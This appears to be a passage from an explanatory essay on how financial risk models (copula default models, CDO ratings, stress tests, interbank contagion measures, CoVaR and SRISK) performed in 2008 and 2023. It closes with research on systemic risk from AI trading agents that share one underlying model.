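M is a shock that hits every borrower, such as a recession or a fall in house prices, and Z is the borrower's own luck. M and Z are independent, and each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The borrower defaults if X falls below a cutoff. For a 5% default rate the cutoff is −1.645, because a standard normal variable falls below that value 5% of the time. The number ρ, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between any two borrowers' values of X. The square roots keep the spread of X the same whatever ρ is, so raising ρ makes defaults cluster without changing how common they are on average.

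Suppose ρ is 0.2 and the common shock M is −2. A shock at least this bad has a probability of about 2.3%. It lowers every score by √0.2 × 2 = 0.894, so a borrower now defaults if √0.8·Z is below −1.645 + 0.894 = −0.751. Dividing by √0.8 gives a threshold of −0.839 for Z. The chance of falling below this threshold is 20%, so about a fifth of the borrowers in a large pool default. In general, the default rate for a given M is Φ((−1.645 − √ρ·M)/√(1−ρ)), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

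| ρ | Ordinary conditions (M = 0) | Severe shock (M = −2) | Extreme shock (M = −3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4.6% | 11% | 16% |
| 0.2 | 3.3% | 20% | 37% |
| 0.5 | 1.0% | 37% | 75% |

The average default rate is 5% in every row. Suppose lenders recover half of each defaulted loan and the senior tranche loses nothing until the pool has lost 12% of its value. After the severe shock, the pool loses about 5.5%, 10% or 18.6%, depending on ρ, and the senior investors lose money only in the last case.

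The column for ordinary conditions helps explain why data from calm years misled people. For a given average default rate, the more closely borrowers' fortunes are linked, the fewer of them default in ordinary conditions. An analyst who saw 1% of loans default year after year might conclude that the loans were very safe, when they could equally have a 5% average default rate and tend to default all at once.

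This model assumes that defaults are linked only through a common cause. It ignores the way one default can lead to others, as when a foreclosed house lowers prices on its street and leaves the neighbours owing more than their homes are worth. The choice of copula is also an assumption. In a two-asset example in GlobalCapital's *Copulas in Finance*, the cutoff for the worst 5% of returns ranges from about −20 to −23 depending on the copula. The worst figure comes from the Clayton copula, which makes the assets especially prone to crash together. A Gaussian copula gives such joint crashes less weight, and a few calm years of data aren't enough to tell which is right.

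### Small errors in the inputs

Coval and colleagues simulated the effect of small errors in an analyst's inputs. They created 40 pools of 100 bonds, each with a 5% chance of defaulting within five years and a 50% recovery rate. They set the default correlation at 20% within each pool and zero between pools. Their 20% produces milder clustering than ρ = 0.2 does in the formula above, so the two scales aren't comparable. The junior tranche of each pool absorbed the first 6% of losses, a middle tranche absorbed the next 6%, and the senior tranche absorbed the rest. They then pooled the 40 middle tranches and divided that pool at the same points to make a CDO-squared.

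To grade each tranche, they compared its simulated chance of a loss with the default rates that Fitch had recorded for corporate bonds. The original middle tranches just reached BBB, the lowest investment grade. Yet 94% of the CDO-squared made from them was graded AAA. The table shows how the grades change if the true default probability or correlation is higher than the analyst assumed. It leaves out plus and minus signs.

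| Tranche | As assumed | Default probability 7.5% | 10% | 12.5% | Correlation 40% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, middle | BBB | B | CCC | CC | BB | B |
| Original, senior | AAA | AAA | A | BBB | A | BBB |
| CDO-squared, middle | AAA | BBB | Off the scale | Off the scale | B | C |
| CDO-squared, senior | AAA | AAA | AAA | B | AAA | AAA |

If the default probability is 10% instead of 5%, the middle tranche of the CDO-squared loses half of its expected payoff. The senior tranche of an original pool loses only 0.01%, but its grade still drops. Grades are this sensitive because investment grades cover a narrow range of default rates. In Fitch's records, annual rates run from 0.02% for AAA bonds to 0.75% for the lowest investment grade, with eight grades in between. The senior tranche of the CDO-squared keeps its AAA grade until the default probability reaches 12.5%, then drops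 straight to B, so testing only modest changes to the inputs could have missed the danger.

The simulation understates the risk in one respect, because it treats defaults in different pools as unrelated. Real CDO-squareds combined pools of American mortgages that all depended on the same housing market. Securities made from other structured securities grew from 2.6% of the CDO market in 1998 to 55% in 2006.

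The ratings performed roughly as the simulation would suggest. In 2007, Moody's downgraded 31% of the tranches it had rated in CDOs backed by mortgages and other consumer debt, and 14% of those initially rated AAA. Of the 30 such AAA tranches that Merrill Lynch underwrote that year, 27 ended up with junk ratings. An index of BBB mortgage securities issued in early 2007 fell from a high of 98 cents on the dollar to about 5 cents by August 2008. AAA tranches made directly from mortgages did much better than AAA tranches of CDOs, even though the same banks built both from subprime loans.

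A AAA rating also did not show when losses were likely to come. A single company can default in a good year because of bad management, but such isolated defaults average out in a large pool of loans. Senior tranches therefore tend to fail when a shock hits many borrowers at once and the whole economy is in trouble. Even if a tranche and a corporate bond had the same chance of default, the tranche was more likely to default when a bank was already losing money elsewhere.

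### Lehman's meltdown scenario

To find out what investors had expected, Gerardi and colleagues examined reports that five large investment banks wrote between 2004 and 2006. They split the growth in foreclosures into two factors: how sensitive foreclosures are to house prices, and how much house prices change. Analysts could have been wrong about either.

The most informative report, from August 2005, covers securities backed by that year's subprime loans. Gerardi and colleagues identify its source only as "Bank B", but *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?* (Foote, Gerardi and Willen, 2012) names Lehman Brothers. Lehman's analysts gave a probability and a loss for each of five scenarios.

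| Scenario | Annual change in house prices | Probability | Loss on the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | +11% | 15% | 1–6% |
| Modestly aggressive | +8% | 15% | 1–6% |
| Base | Slowing to +5% | 50% | 1–6% |
| Pessimistic | 0% for three years, then +5% | 15% | 11.1% |
| Meltdown | −5% for three years, then +5% | 5% | 17.1% |

House prices then did slightly worse than in the meltdown scenario. By 2008, the market prices of comparable securities implied losses of 17–22%, and a 2012 forecast of the losses was about 22%. The analysts had estimated the loss in a crash quite accurately, although their data contained no crash. But the probabilities they assigned to their scenarios gave an expected loss of only about 3–7%.

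Other analysts could estimate the sensitivity too, partly by comparing cities. In Greeley, Colorado, where house prices had risen 6% since borrowers took out their loans, borrowers were behind on 20% of the loans. In Bakersfield, California, where prices had risen 88%, the figure was 2%. One bank fitted a curve to such differences in April 2006. If the curve is extended to a 20% fall in prices, it gives a 35% delinquency rate and a 4% loss after two years. The actual figures were 39% and 4.27%.

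Standard & Poor's did worse when, in September 2005, it tested a scenario in which house prices fell by 30% for half the loans and 10% for the rest. It estimated a lifetime loss of 5.8% and expected no downgrades of investment-grade securities. Analysts at one bank reported at the time that they had calculated more than twice that loss under the same scenario. The agency's estimate of losses in a crash was wrong, regardless of how likely a crash was. Gerardi and colleagues think the agency underestimated how strongly foreclosures depend on prices. The economist Deborah Lucas, commenting on their paper, thought it more likely that the agency had failed to model how defaults within a pool were correlated.

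Lucas also doubted that the banks' reports, including the 5% estimate, showed what anyone believed. Analysts write such reports to help sell securities, and reporting a high probability of a housing crash would have amounted to advice not to buy. Foote and colleagues offer some evidence that the optimism was sincere. The firms closest to subprime lending lost the most, and executives at the investment bank Bear Stearns had put their own money into its subprime funds.

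Lehman's whole set of scenarios looks optimistic compared with history. That is better evidence that 5% was too low than the crash itself, which can't prove it because events with a 5% probability do happen. Adjusted for inflation, house prices had risen by less than 1% a year between 1890 and 2004, yet Lehman's analysts gave an 80% probability to growth of about 5% or more. Lucas added that an unprecedented rise might well lead to an unprecedented fall. But academic economists were still arguing about whether prices were too high, and Foote and colleagues concede that economic theory gave them no clear prediction.

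Even a 5% chance of a meltdown should have worried the buyers of the safest tranches. Only the meltdown scenario threatened any AAA tranche, and according to Fitch's records, a AAA bond has a 0.19% chance of defaulting within ten years. If just one meltdown in 20 had led to a default on a AAA tranche, the tranche's chance of default would have been 0.25%, too high for that rating. Lehman's analysts spent no time on what the scenario would mean.

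They based their conditional estimates on evidence about borrowers, but the probability of the scenario mostly on judgment. The expert forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress are also conditional on a scenario. The Lehman scenarios took house prices as given, although foreclosures could push prices down further, and losses that spread from bank to bank could cut off credit to new buyers. Nicholas Souleles, another economist who commented on the paper, argued that these effects were much harder to predict than the defaults.

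### The stress test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

A stress test checks whether a company would survive a crash, without estimating how likely the crash is. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that Congress set up to support home lending, held or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of American mortgages in mid-2008. A 1992 law required a new regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), to check every quarter that each company had enough capital to survive ten years of severe housing losses and extreme interest rates. The test took almost a decade to design and took effect in 2002. That year, the economists Joseph Stiglitz, Jonathan Orszag and Peter Orszag concluded that a company meeting the standard had an "effectively zero" risk of insolvency.

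Both companies reported more capital than the test required in all 24 quarters it was in force. In September 2008, a few months after the last of those quarters, the government declared them insolvent and took control. The rescue eventually cost the Treasury $187.5 billion.

Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015), in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, reran the regulator's published equations for 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, which made up about three-quarters of the companies' business. They used actual house prices and interest rates, so a poor economic forecast could not explain any errors. Defaults during the crisis were still four to five times what the model predicted. At the end of 2007, for instance, the actual two-year default rate was about 2%, while the model predicted roughly 0.5%.

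OFHEO had estimated the model from loans taken out between 1979 and 1997, and never re-estimated it. In data from before 2000, borrowers who put down less than 10% were about four times as likely to default as those who put down at least 40%. In data from the seven years to the end of 2008, they were 16 times as likely. Re-estimating the model every quarter, using only the data available by then, would have cut its forecast errors by about half after 2006. Adding local unemployment and county-level house prices would have reduced the errors further, while adding credit scores and loan paperwork would have made little difference.

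The capital requirement calculated with the original model did not exceed the legal minimum until the third quarter of 2008, when the companies failed. Re-estimating the model regularly would have produced the warning nine months earlier, and adding the extra variables would have gained another six months. Some of this improvement depends on hindsight, because Frame and colleagues chose the variables after the crash, but the existing model could have been re-estimated without it.

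The test also used a mild crash. Its house prices followed those of Texas and three neighbouring states from 1984 to 1993, rising slightly for ten quarters before falling by 11%. The real fall was 18% and began at once, when many of the loans were new and most likely to default. With the actual path of prices as its scenario, the fullest version of the model would have given a warning in the third quarter of 2006, two years before the rescue. Frame and colleagues fault the assumption that prices would rise first, but not the mildness of the crash in itself. A regulator can always imagine something worse, and holding enough capital for every imaginable crash would make mortgages very expensive.

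The test also covered only the loans that the companies already held, as if they would stop doing business on the day of the test. Re-estimating the model would not have fixed this. More than half of the loans that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007, so an earlier test could not include them. As a result, even the improved model implied that the companies could have survived the same crash two years earlier with no capital, which Frame and colleagues find implausible. In 2002, the government's auditors had advised against including future loans because any assumption about them would be speculative.

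### Whether the models were wrong or misused

Löffler (2009) argues that the standard risk models were adequate, and that the crash surprised banks because risk managers failed to apply them or senior managers overruled the results.

There is plenty of evidence of misuse. An analyst at one rating agency complained in 2007 that its model missed "half" of a deal's risk, and added that "it could be structured by cows and we would rate it". On a conference call in March 2007, Fitch told investors that its model assumed steadily rising house prices and would break down completely if prices fell by 1 or 2% for an extended period. The banks that issued the securities also paid for the ratings. Banking rules made the top grade more valuable, because banks needed only half as much capital for AAA securities as for other investment-grade ones.

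The defence fits the Lehman report best. Its loss estimates were good, and readers who ignored the meltdown scenario can't blame the model for what followed. But the model did not help them estimate the probability of a crash, which mattered more than any other number in the report, and using the same tools better would not have provided that estimate.

The stress test supports the defence only in part. OFHEO could have halved the errors with routine maintenance, but it had strong reasons not to. The law required it to publish enough detail for anyone to reproduce the results, so every change meant a new round of public consultation. Congress set OFHEO's budget each year, and Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac spent $172 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2007. These pressures explain the old parameters but not the decision to leave out future loans, which was made openly and for technical reasons.

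The defence is weakest for the CDO ratings. The Gaussian copula gives correct answers if its inputs and its form of dependence are right, so in a narrow sense the mathematics did not fail. But an analyst with seven years of data could not have distinguished a 5% default probability from 7.5%, a difference large enough to lower a CDO-squared tranche from AAA to BBB. Coval and colleagues suggest treating the inputs as uncertain and averaging over their possible values, in which case far fewer securities would have qualified for AAA.

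In practice, it is hard to tell a wrong model from a gamed one. These numbers determined how much capital companies had to hold, so errors in them could do more harm than errors in a private forecast. Banks had a reason to favour securities whose risks the ratings missed, because those offered higher returns for the same grade. Since OFHEO had published every equation, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac could see which risks its test would overlook before taking them.

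## Measuring contagion between banks

Mortgage-loss models estimate how many borrowers will default together, but not what happens when the lender that bears the losses owes money to other lenders. Economists have studied this kind of contagion using two sorts of data. Balance sheets show how much banks owe one another, so economists can trace who would lose money if one of them failed. Share prices show how closely investors expect banks' fortunes to move together, whatever the reason.

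### Clearing a chain of debts

A bank's ability to pay its debts depends partly on whether other banks pay theirs. *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems* (Eisenberg and Noe, 2001) showed how to calculate what every bank can pay when some can't pay all they owe.

Suppose bank A owes bank B $10 million but has only $4 million. B owes bank C $10 million and has $3 million besides its claim on A. A pays B $4 million, so B has $7 million, which it pays to C. B's owners absorb $3 million of A's $6 million shortfall, and C loses the other $3 million. C fails only if its capital, the amount by which its assets exceed its debts, was less than $3 million before the loss.

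In general, each bank pays the smaller of what it owes and what it has:

pᵢ = min(dᵢ, cᵢ + Σⱼ aⱼᵢ·pⱼ)

Here pᵢ is the total bank i pays, dᵢ is the total it owes, and cᵢ is the value of its assets outside the banking system after any losses. The last term adds up what bank i receives from other banks, where aⱼᵢ is the share of bank j's debts that j owes to i.

Real interbank loans often run in circles, so there may be no bank A to start from. The same circularity makes it hard to put the steps of gradual disempowerment in order, but it is not much of a problem for calculating what banks pay each other. Eisenberg and Noe proved that a consistent set of payments always exists and that, under mild conditions, there is only one. It can be computed by starting with every bank paying in full, reducing the payments of banks that can't, and repeating until nothing changes.

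In this calculation, losses pass from one bank to another but never grow. In the example, A's $6 million shortfall costs B's owners $3 million and C $3 million. Losses can grow if bankruptcy itself is expensive. Suppose legal fees and hurried sales destroy half of a failed bank's remaining assets. A then pays only $2 million, B has $5 million and pays $2.5 million, and C loses $7.5 million, which is more than A's original shortfall.

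### Simulations of real banking systems

From the late 1990s, researchers used similar calculations to test real banking systems. Most simulated the failure of one bank and checked whether its creditors' losses exceeded their capital. *Simulation methods to assess the danger of contagion in interbank markets* (Upper, 2011) reviewed more than 15 of these studies. There was good reason to expect contagion, because at the end of 2006 the median bank in five of eight rich countries had lent other banks more than its capital.

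Yet the simulations produced little contagion. An early version of the review, *Using counterfactual simulations to assess the danger of contagion in interbank markets*, appeared on 22 August 2007, as the financial crisis began. It described contagious defaults as unlikely, though possible in some countries and very costly if they happened. The worst cases in the studies were large.

| Banking system | Worst case: share of banking assets in banks that fail by contagion |
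|---|---|
| Germany, ignoring guarantees | 76% |
| Germany, with guarantees from the state and other banks | 15% |
| Belgium | 20% |
| Italy | 16% |
| United Kingdom | 16% |
| Netherlands, after a Dutch bank fails | 7% |

These figures depend heavily on the researchers' assumptions. The 76% fell below 10% if German banks could cancel out debts they owed each other. Most studies assumed that no government would step in, which exaggerates contagion. Many left out derivatives and almost all left out knock-on failures abroad, which makes contagion look too rare. Researchers also had to guess how much creditors would lose when a bank failed, and past failures are a poor guide. The German bank Herstatt collapsed in 1974, and its creditors had recovered 72% of their money by 1999. Creditors of BCCI, which failed in 1991, expected to lose almost everything but got about half back.

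The researchers often did not know which banks had lent to which. Among 100 banks there are 9,900 possible lending relationships, but balance sheets give only 200 figures, each bank's total lending to the others and its total borrowing from them. Researchers usually assumed that banks spread their loans as evenly as these totals allowed, although real banks deal with a limited number of partners. Upper expected this assumption to make contagion look less likely but more severe, because when many lenders share a loss, each can absorb its share until the loss becomes too large for all of them. Italian data fitted this expectation, while in Dutch data the method underestimated contagion generally.

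*Risk Assessment for Banking Systems* (Elsinger, Lehar and Summer, 2006) improved on the single-failure tests by exposing all Austrian banks to the same random movements in markets and the economy, and counting how often a bank failed because another bank had not paid it. The table gives the share of scenarios in which this happened within a quarter.

| Assumption | Failed banks pay other banks nothing | Bankruptcy costs nothing |
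|---|---|---|
| Main version | 0.86% | 0.045% |
| Interbank loans spread evenly | 2.02% | 0.92% |
| Market losses and loan losses arrive together | 1.31% | 0.11% |
| Market losses build up over three months instead of ten trading days | 3.18% | 0.62% |

Contagion is rare in every version, but how rare varies widely. If bankruptcy costs nothing, spreading the loans evenly makes contagion about 20 times as common. This is the opposite of the bias Upper expected. A regulator who knew only the banks' totals therefore could not have treated the result as either a lower or an upper bound.

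The scenarios also show that contagion is much more likely when a common cause has weakened many banks. In the version where market and loan losses arrive together and failed banks pay nothing, Elsinger and colleagues sorted the scenarios by how many banks failed from their own losses. Contagion followed in about one scenario in 1,000 when there were five or fewer such failures, but in 84% of scenarios when there were between 21 and 50. Banks that have just lost money on the same bad loans have little capital left to absorb one another's failures. A test in which one bank fails while all the others are healthy will therefore nearly always find that the system is safe. Most of the studies in Upper's review used this kind of test.

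### How much the links can add

Glasserman and Young (2013), in *How Likely is Contagion in Financial Networks?*, found a way around the missing data. They compared a banking system with an imaginary copy in which nobody had cut any bank's ties to households and firms but all loans between banks had gone. They then calculated the most that the interbank links could add to expected losses, whatever the pattern of lending. If every bank has the same chance δ of failing from its own losses, the maximum increase is:

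δ / (1 − β)

where β is the largest share of any bank's debts that it owes to other banks. They estimated β at 43% for large European banks. With a 1% chance of failure, the links add at most 0.01/0.57, or 1.75%. Even if each dollar of shortfall caused another 50 cents of bankruptcy costs, the increase would be no more than 4.2%.

The limit rises in proportion to δ, so if a recession raised each bank's chance of failure to 10%, the links could add as much as 17.5% to expected loss. The proof also excludes heavy-tailed losses, in which extreme disasters are relatively common. Expected loss is an average over good and bad years, so a once-in-a-century collapse hardly affects it. Someone worried about losing the whole system would also want to know how large that collapse would be.

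Other theoretical work concentrates on such extremes. Gai and Kapadia (2008), in *Contagion in Financial Networks*, describe financial systems as robust yet fragile. Contagion may be very unlikely but extremely widespread when it occurs, and a system that has survived large shocks may not survive the next one. According to Acemoglu and Ozdaglar, in *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks*, dense lending between banks helps them absorb small shocks by sharing them out, but the same links spread the damage when a shock exceeds a certain size. Haldane and May approached banking through May's earlier work on the stability of ecosystems.

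### Fire sales and withdrawn funding

Upper knew of no bank that had failed because of losses on loans to other banks, though Herstatt's collapse came close to causing such a failure. This could mean that interbank lending is not an important channel of contagion, or that governments keep stepping in before such failures can happen. An earlier study of 104 bank failures found that almost three-quarters had involved a bailout.

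The important exception in 2008 was Lehman Brothers, whose bankruptcy caused large losses for its creditors. No major institution failed because of those losses, partly because of enormous government support. The damage spread mainly by other routes. Some of the creditors were money-market funds, which investors treat much like bank accounts because a share is always supposed to be worth a dollar. When Lehman's debts lost their value, one fund could no longer pay a dollar a share, and investors began withdrawing money from other funds too. None of the simulation models included money-market funds.

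The models also left out how banks behave. A simulated bank keeps lending to a troubled partner until the partner fails. Real lenders usually see trouble coming and refuse to renew their loans, which protects them but makes the failure more likely. The price of insurance against a Lehman default had been rising for months before September 2008, and Lehman found it increasingly hard to borrow. A model that takes the loans as fixed can't represent this reinforcing feedback.

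Upper's review describes a 2006 study of Swiss banks in which Müller simulated every bank demanding its interbank loans back at once. Banks with almost 90% of the system's assets ran out of cash, but those that became insolvent, meaning their debts exceeded their assets, held less than 5%. A bank that has run out of cash may still own plenty of good loans that it can't sell in time.

A bank that sells its securities quickly may spread its losses to banks that have never lent to it. Suppose a bank has $100 million of securities and $5 million of capital, and its lenders require its assets to be no more than 20 times its capital. A $1 million loss leaves it with $99 million of assets and $4 million of capital, so it must sell $19 million of securities. If these sales push the price down by 1%, the remaining $80 million loses $0.8 million. Capital is now $3.2 million, and the bank has to sell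 another $15.2 million. Every other bank with the same securities has also lost 1% on them, and some may now have to sell too.

The fire-sale channel interacts with the others, and adding up separate estimates for each channel would miss that interaction. Roukny, Bersini and colleagues (2013), in *Default Cascades in Complex Networks*, found that the pattern of lending substantially affects contagion, but only when assets are hard to sell. *How interbank lending amplifies overlapping portfolio contagion* (2013) looks at Austrian banks again and finds that loans between banks worsen the contagion that comes from owning the same assets.

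Losses can spread even when nobody defaults or sells. If investors lose confidence in a bank, its debts fall in price, and anyone who holds them has to record a loss. Glasserman and Young cite an estimate from the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, that such write-downs caused about two-thirds of the losses from borrowers' declining credit quality during the crisis, and defaults caused the rest.

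Upper concluded that the simulations had played no significant part in policy during the crisis and that better versions would probably not have helped much. Without hindsight, hardly anyone would have thought to add the rule about a one-dollar share price. At worst, such models could create "a false sense of security". They were more useful for identifying banks that could trigger contagion. In Upper's own work on German data, some banks appeared as possible triggers however the model was set up, and a Mexican study found that a few small banks could bring down others.

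### DebtRank

In the standard simulations, a bank that loses 90% of its capital doesn't harm its creditors, because it can still pay them. *DebtRank* (Battiston, Puliga and colleagues, 2012) proposed a measure in which banks pass on distress before they default.

The impact of bank i on its creditor j is the loan divided by the creditor's capital, up to a maximum of 1:

Wᵢⱼ = min(1, loan from j to i / capital of j)

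Each bank also has a level of distress h between 0 (healthy) and 1 (in default). When a bank becomes distressed, the distress of each of its creditors rises by W times the bank's own distress. A bank passes on distress only once, which stops the same loss from circulating endlessly. DebtRank is the resulting distress of all banks, weighted by their economic importance, minus the distress the modeller put in at the start.

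Suppose bank B, with $20 million of capital, has lent $10 million to bank A, and bank C, with $25 million of capital, has lent $10 million to B. If A defaults and its creditors recover nothing, B loses half its capital, so its distress is 0.5. C's distress is 0.5 × 10/25, or 0.2. Battiston and colleagues weight each bank by its share of all lending, which here is half each for B and C. A's DebtRank is therefore 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.35. In Eisenberg and Noe's calculation, C would lose nothing, because B still has $10 million of capital and can pay in full.

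The true effect on C is probably somewhere in between. A loan to a bank loses value when the bank weakens, as the write-downs in 2008 showed, but when a bank loses half its capital, its debts do not usually lose half their value. DebtRank assumes that the two losses are proportional rather than estimating the relationship from data.

Battiston and colleagues applied the measure to the 22 largest borrowers from the Federal Reserve's emergency lending programmes, which at their peak had lent about $1.2 trillion. Early in the crisis, the average DebtRank was 0.08, meaning that an average borrower's default would put about 8% of the network's value in distress. At the peak of the crisis, it was 0.52. The correlation between a bank's assets and its DebtRank never reached 0.4, so size was a poor guide to the danger. In another test, they reduced the health of all 22 banks by 10%, and the total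 loss was between 22% and 65%, depending on the date.

Battiston and colleagues urge caution about these numbers because their network is only a proxy for the real one. The loans between the 22 borrowers were confidential, so they used the shares that the borrowers owned in one another at the end of 2007. They set the strength of the largest links using an average from Brazil, the only country with published data, and increased the links' strength as the borrowers' share prices fell. The pattern of links did not change during the crisis, so the rise from 0.08 to 0.52 reflects falling share prices, not new information about lending. They also suggest using DebtRank as an early warning because it responded well before the peak of the crisis, but some of that warning was already visible in the stock market.

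### CoVaR and SRISK

Other economists used market prices more directly. Adrian and Brunnermeier (2016), in *CoVaR*, extended value at risk from one bank to the whole financial system. They asked how bad the system's rare losses become when a particular bank is in trouble. At the 99% level, CoVaR is the number that satisfies:

P(system's loss ≥ CoVaR | bank's loss = its value at risk) = 1%

The part that they attribute to the bank is the difference between its bad and normal times:

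ΔCoVaR = CoVaR when the bank is at its value at risk − CoVaR when the bank is at its median

For example, if the system's 99th-percentile weekly loss is 6% when the bank has a normal week and 10% when the bank has a very bad one, the bank's ΔCoVaR is four percentage points. An analyst can estimate this from past share prices without loan data.

A similar measure from the International Monetary Fund uses the price of insurance against default. Macrosynergy's *How systemic financial risk is measured* reports that in March 2008, Wells Fargo's risk given trouble at the insurer AIG was 490% above a level that would otherwise have been unusually high for the bank.

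These figures measure association. Wells Fargo and AIG could suffer together because one owed the other money, or because both depended on American mortgages. Adrian and Brunnermeier acknowledge that ΔCoVaR doesn't separate contagion from a common cause. This may not matter much to a regulator who wants to know how much capital banks need, but it matters a great deal to one deciding whether to limit loans between banks, because such a limit wouldn't reduce their shared exposure to mortgages.

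Brownlees and Engle (2017), in *SRISK*, instead estimate how much capital a company would lack after a market crash:

SRISK = k·D − (1 − k)·W·(1 − LRMES)

D is the company's debts and W is the market value of its shares. The fraction k is the capital it needs relative to its total assets, often 8%. LRMES, the long-run marginal expected shortfall, is the proportion of W that the company would be expected to lose if the market fell sharply, for instance by 40% over six months. A positive SRISK means the company would be short of capital in the crash. The sum of the positive figures is an estimate of what rescuing the whole system might cost.

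Silicon Valley Bank, for example, had about $195 billion of debts at the end of 2022, mostly deposits, and its shares were worth about $16 billion just before it failed in March 2023. If the shares would have lost half their value in a crash, the bank's SRISK was 0.08 × 195 − 0.92 × 16 × 0.5, or about $8.2 billion.

SRISK is a conditional estimate, like the loss Lehman's analysts attached to their meltdown scenario, and it gives no probability for the crash. Unlike their estimate, it doesn't require a model of borrowers, but it does rely on investors having noticed what a company owns and how risky those assets are.

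### Testing the measures on past crises

The market-based measures appeared to work well when their designers applied them to 2008, but this is weaker evidence than a test on events the designers did not have in mind, because researchers who design a measure after a crisis know what it needs to detect. Adrian and Brunnermeier found that a forward-looking version of their measure, calculated with data up to the end of 2006, would have predicted more than a third of the ΔCoVaR that later occurred. Brownlees and Engle found that SRISK placed Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac, Bear Stearns, Morgan Stanley and Lehman Brothers among the riskiest companies as early as the first quarter of 2005. At the time, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were passing the official stress test every quarter.

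In *Back to the Future*, Brownlees, Chabot and colleagues (2020) tested CoVaR and SRISK on eight panics that took place before the United States had federal deposit insurance, using share prices and balance sheets from New York banks before 1933. Both measures helped identify, up to six months ahead, which banks would be most affected, and they added information that ordinary risk measures missed. They were only somewhat effective at predicting when a panic would occur.

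In *Systemic risk and the macroeconomy*, Giglio, Kelly and Pruitt (2016) tested whether high readings on 19 measures of systemic risk came before unusually bad months for industrial production and other economic indicators. They used several decades of data from the United States and Europe. They concentrated on the worst outcomes because a measure might predict disasters well but average months poorly.

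Most of the measures did poorly on their own, as Giglio and colleagues had already reported in a 2013 draft. The researchers then combined them into an index of what they had in common, which predicted downturns in data not used to build it. This may be because each measure tracks one channel, such as borrowing or the availability of credit, and different crises involve different channels. The index predicted booms poorly. According to Chicago Booth's *How to forecast an economic meltdown*, a calm financial system does not make an economy grow quickly.

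The same article notes that the Federal Reserve tends to cut interest rates when financial risk rises. The cuts don't fully prevent the downturn, but they presumably soften it, so a good measure of risk will look worse than it is. Almost any test of a warning has this problem, and a forecast of disempowerment would have it too if the forecast provoked resistance.

Risk forecasts also become less consistent during market distress, when people need them most. *Model Risk of Risk Models* (Danielsson, James and colleagues, 2016) compared the forecasts of several widely used models for the same assets on the same day. The forecasts were similar in calm periods, but the gap between the highest and lowest grew much wider during distress. A regulator who compared models in a quiet year would therefore have gained confidence in them for the wrong reason, since they agreed mostly because markets were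 calm.

### The bank failures of 2023

Neither family of measures suited the way Silicon Valley Bank failed. The bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. Over 90% of its deposits were above the federal insurance limit, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. On 9 March 2023 they withdrew $42 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day. Signature Bank in New York failed two days later.

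Even with no market crash, the SRISK formula gives a shortfall of about $0.9 billion for the figures above (0.08 × 195 − 0.92 × 16), so Silicon Valley Bank was already slightly below the 8% standard. But regulators usually use such measures to rank companies in dollars and see which could do the most damage. A bank ten times as large with the same ratios would have had an SRISK of $82 billion and ranked far above Silicon Valley Bank. The government nevertheless considered the two failures dangerous enough to guarantee all deposits at both banks under a legal exception for systemic risk.

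Brownlees and Engle defined SRISK as a shortfall in a market crash, and American share prices fell by less than 5% that week. It is fair to say that the measure was never meant to give the odds of one bank failing in an ordinary market, but that leaves regulators without a number for this sort of failure. The formula treats deposits that customers can withdraw by phone in an afternoon the same as debts that fall due in ten years. ΔCoVaR would have been little better at detecting the danger, because it relies on past share prices and the bank had not had a run like this before.

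Interbank simulations would probably have missed the contagion from Silicon Valley Bank too, because its failure frightened the customers of other banks with similar bonds and depositors, whether or not those banks had lent it money. The information needed to spot the problem was in the bank's public accounts, but an analyst had to think of combining the losses on its bonds with the share of its deposits that was uninsured.

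### Trading agents that share an AI model

Banks and investment firms are starting to use AI agents, which can take actions such as placing trades as well as give advice. If many of these agents run on the same underlying model, they could make the same mistake at the same time. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, distinguish this from the case where firms use different models that behave alike under stress because they learned from similar data. They do not estimate how likely either case is. They criticise the European Union's AI Act for presuming that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. They argue that decades of work on finance show that systemic risk depends on how the parts of a system interact. A small model inside many critical services might be more dangerous than a large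 one that few people use, much as a bank's DebtRank was only loosely related to its size.

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), two Federal Reserve economists writing in a personal capacity, model this concern mathematically in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. Their main result is that a shared model creates a risk that does not shrink as the number of agents grows. For example, suppose 1,000 agents each make a harmful trade on 1% of days. If their mistakes are independent, about ten agents go wrong on a typical day, and almost never more than 30. Now suppose a tenth of each agent's mistakes come from a fault in the shared model. Each agent is still wrong on 1% of days, but on about one day in 1,000 they all go wrong together. Adding another 9,000 agents would not make such days rarer.

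In Nagaraj and Lee's model, agents can also infect one another, for instance when one acts on another's faulty output. Such faults die out if each faulty agent misleads fewer than one other on average. If the average is 0.5, one initial fault leads to about two faulty agents in total (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on). If it is 0.9, the total is about ten, and above 1 a fault can spread through much of the network. Dividing the network into separate segments helps to keep the average below 1. But agents may also persuade one another, which can spread a fault even where the technical connections are safe. If agents defer to their peers more during a crisis, their behaviour becomes linked even without a shared fault.

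The model's numbers are illustrative, so it does not estimate the probability of an AI-driven financial crisis. Nagaraj and Lee describe fitting it to real data as the main open problem. An analyst would need to know which firms use which AI models for which decisions, and how often those models' errors coincide. This gap resembles the lack of data on interbank loans.

Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, had language models play trading games that economists had used to study how people copy one another. The models relied mainly on their own information and followed the crowd less than people did, although instructions to maximise profit could make them herd. Replacing human traders with AI might therefore reduce panics that spread by imitation. The experiments don't rule out the danger from a shared fault, because copies of the same model can misread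 news in the same way even if they never see one another's trades.

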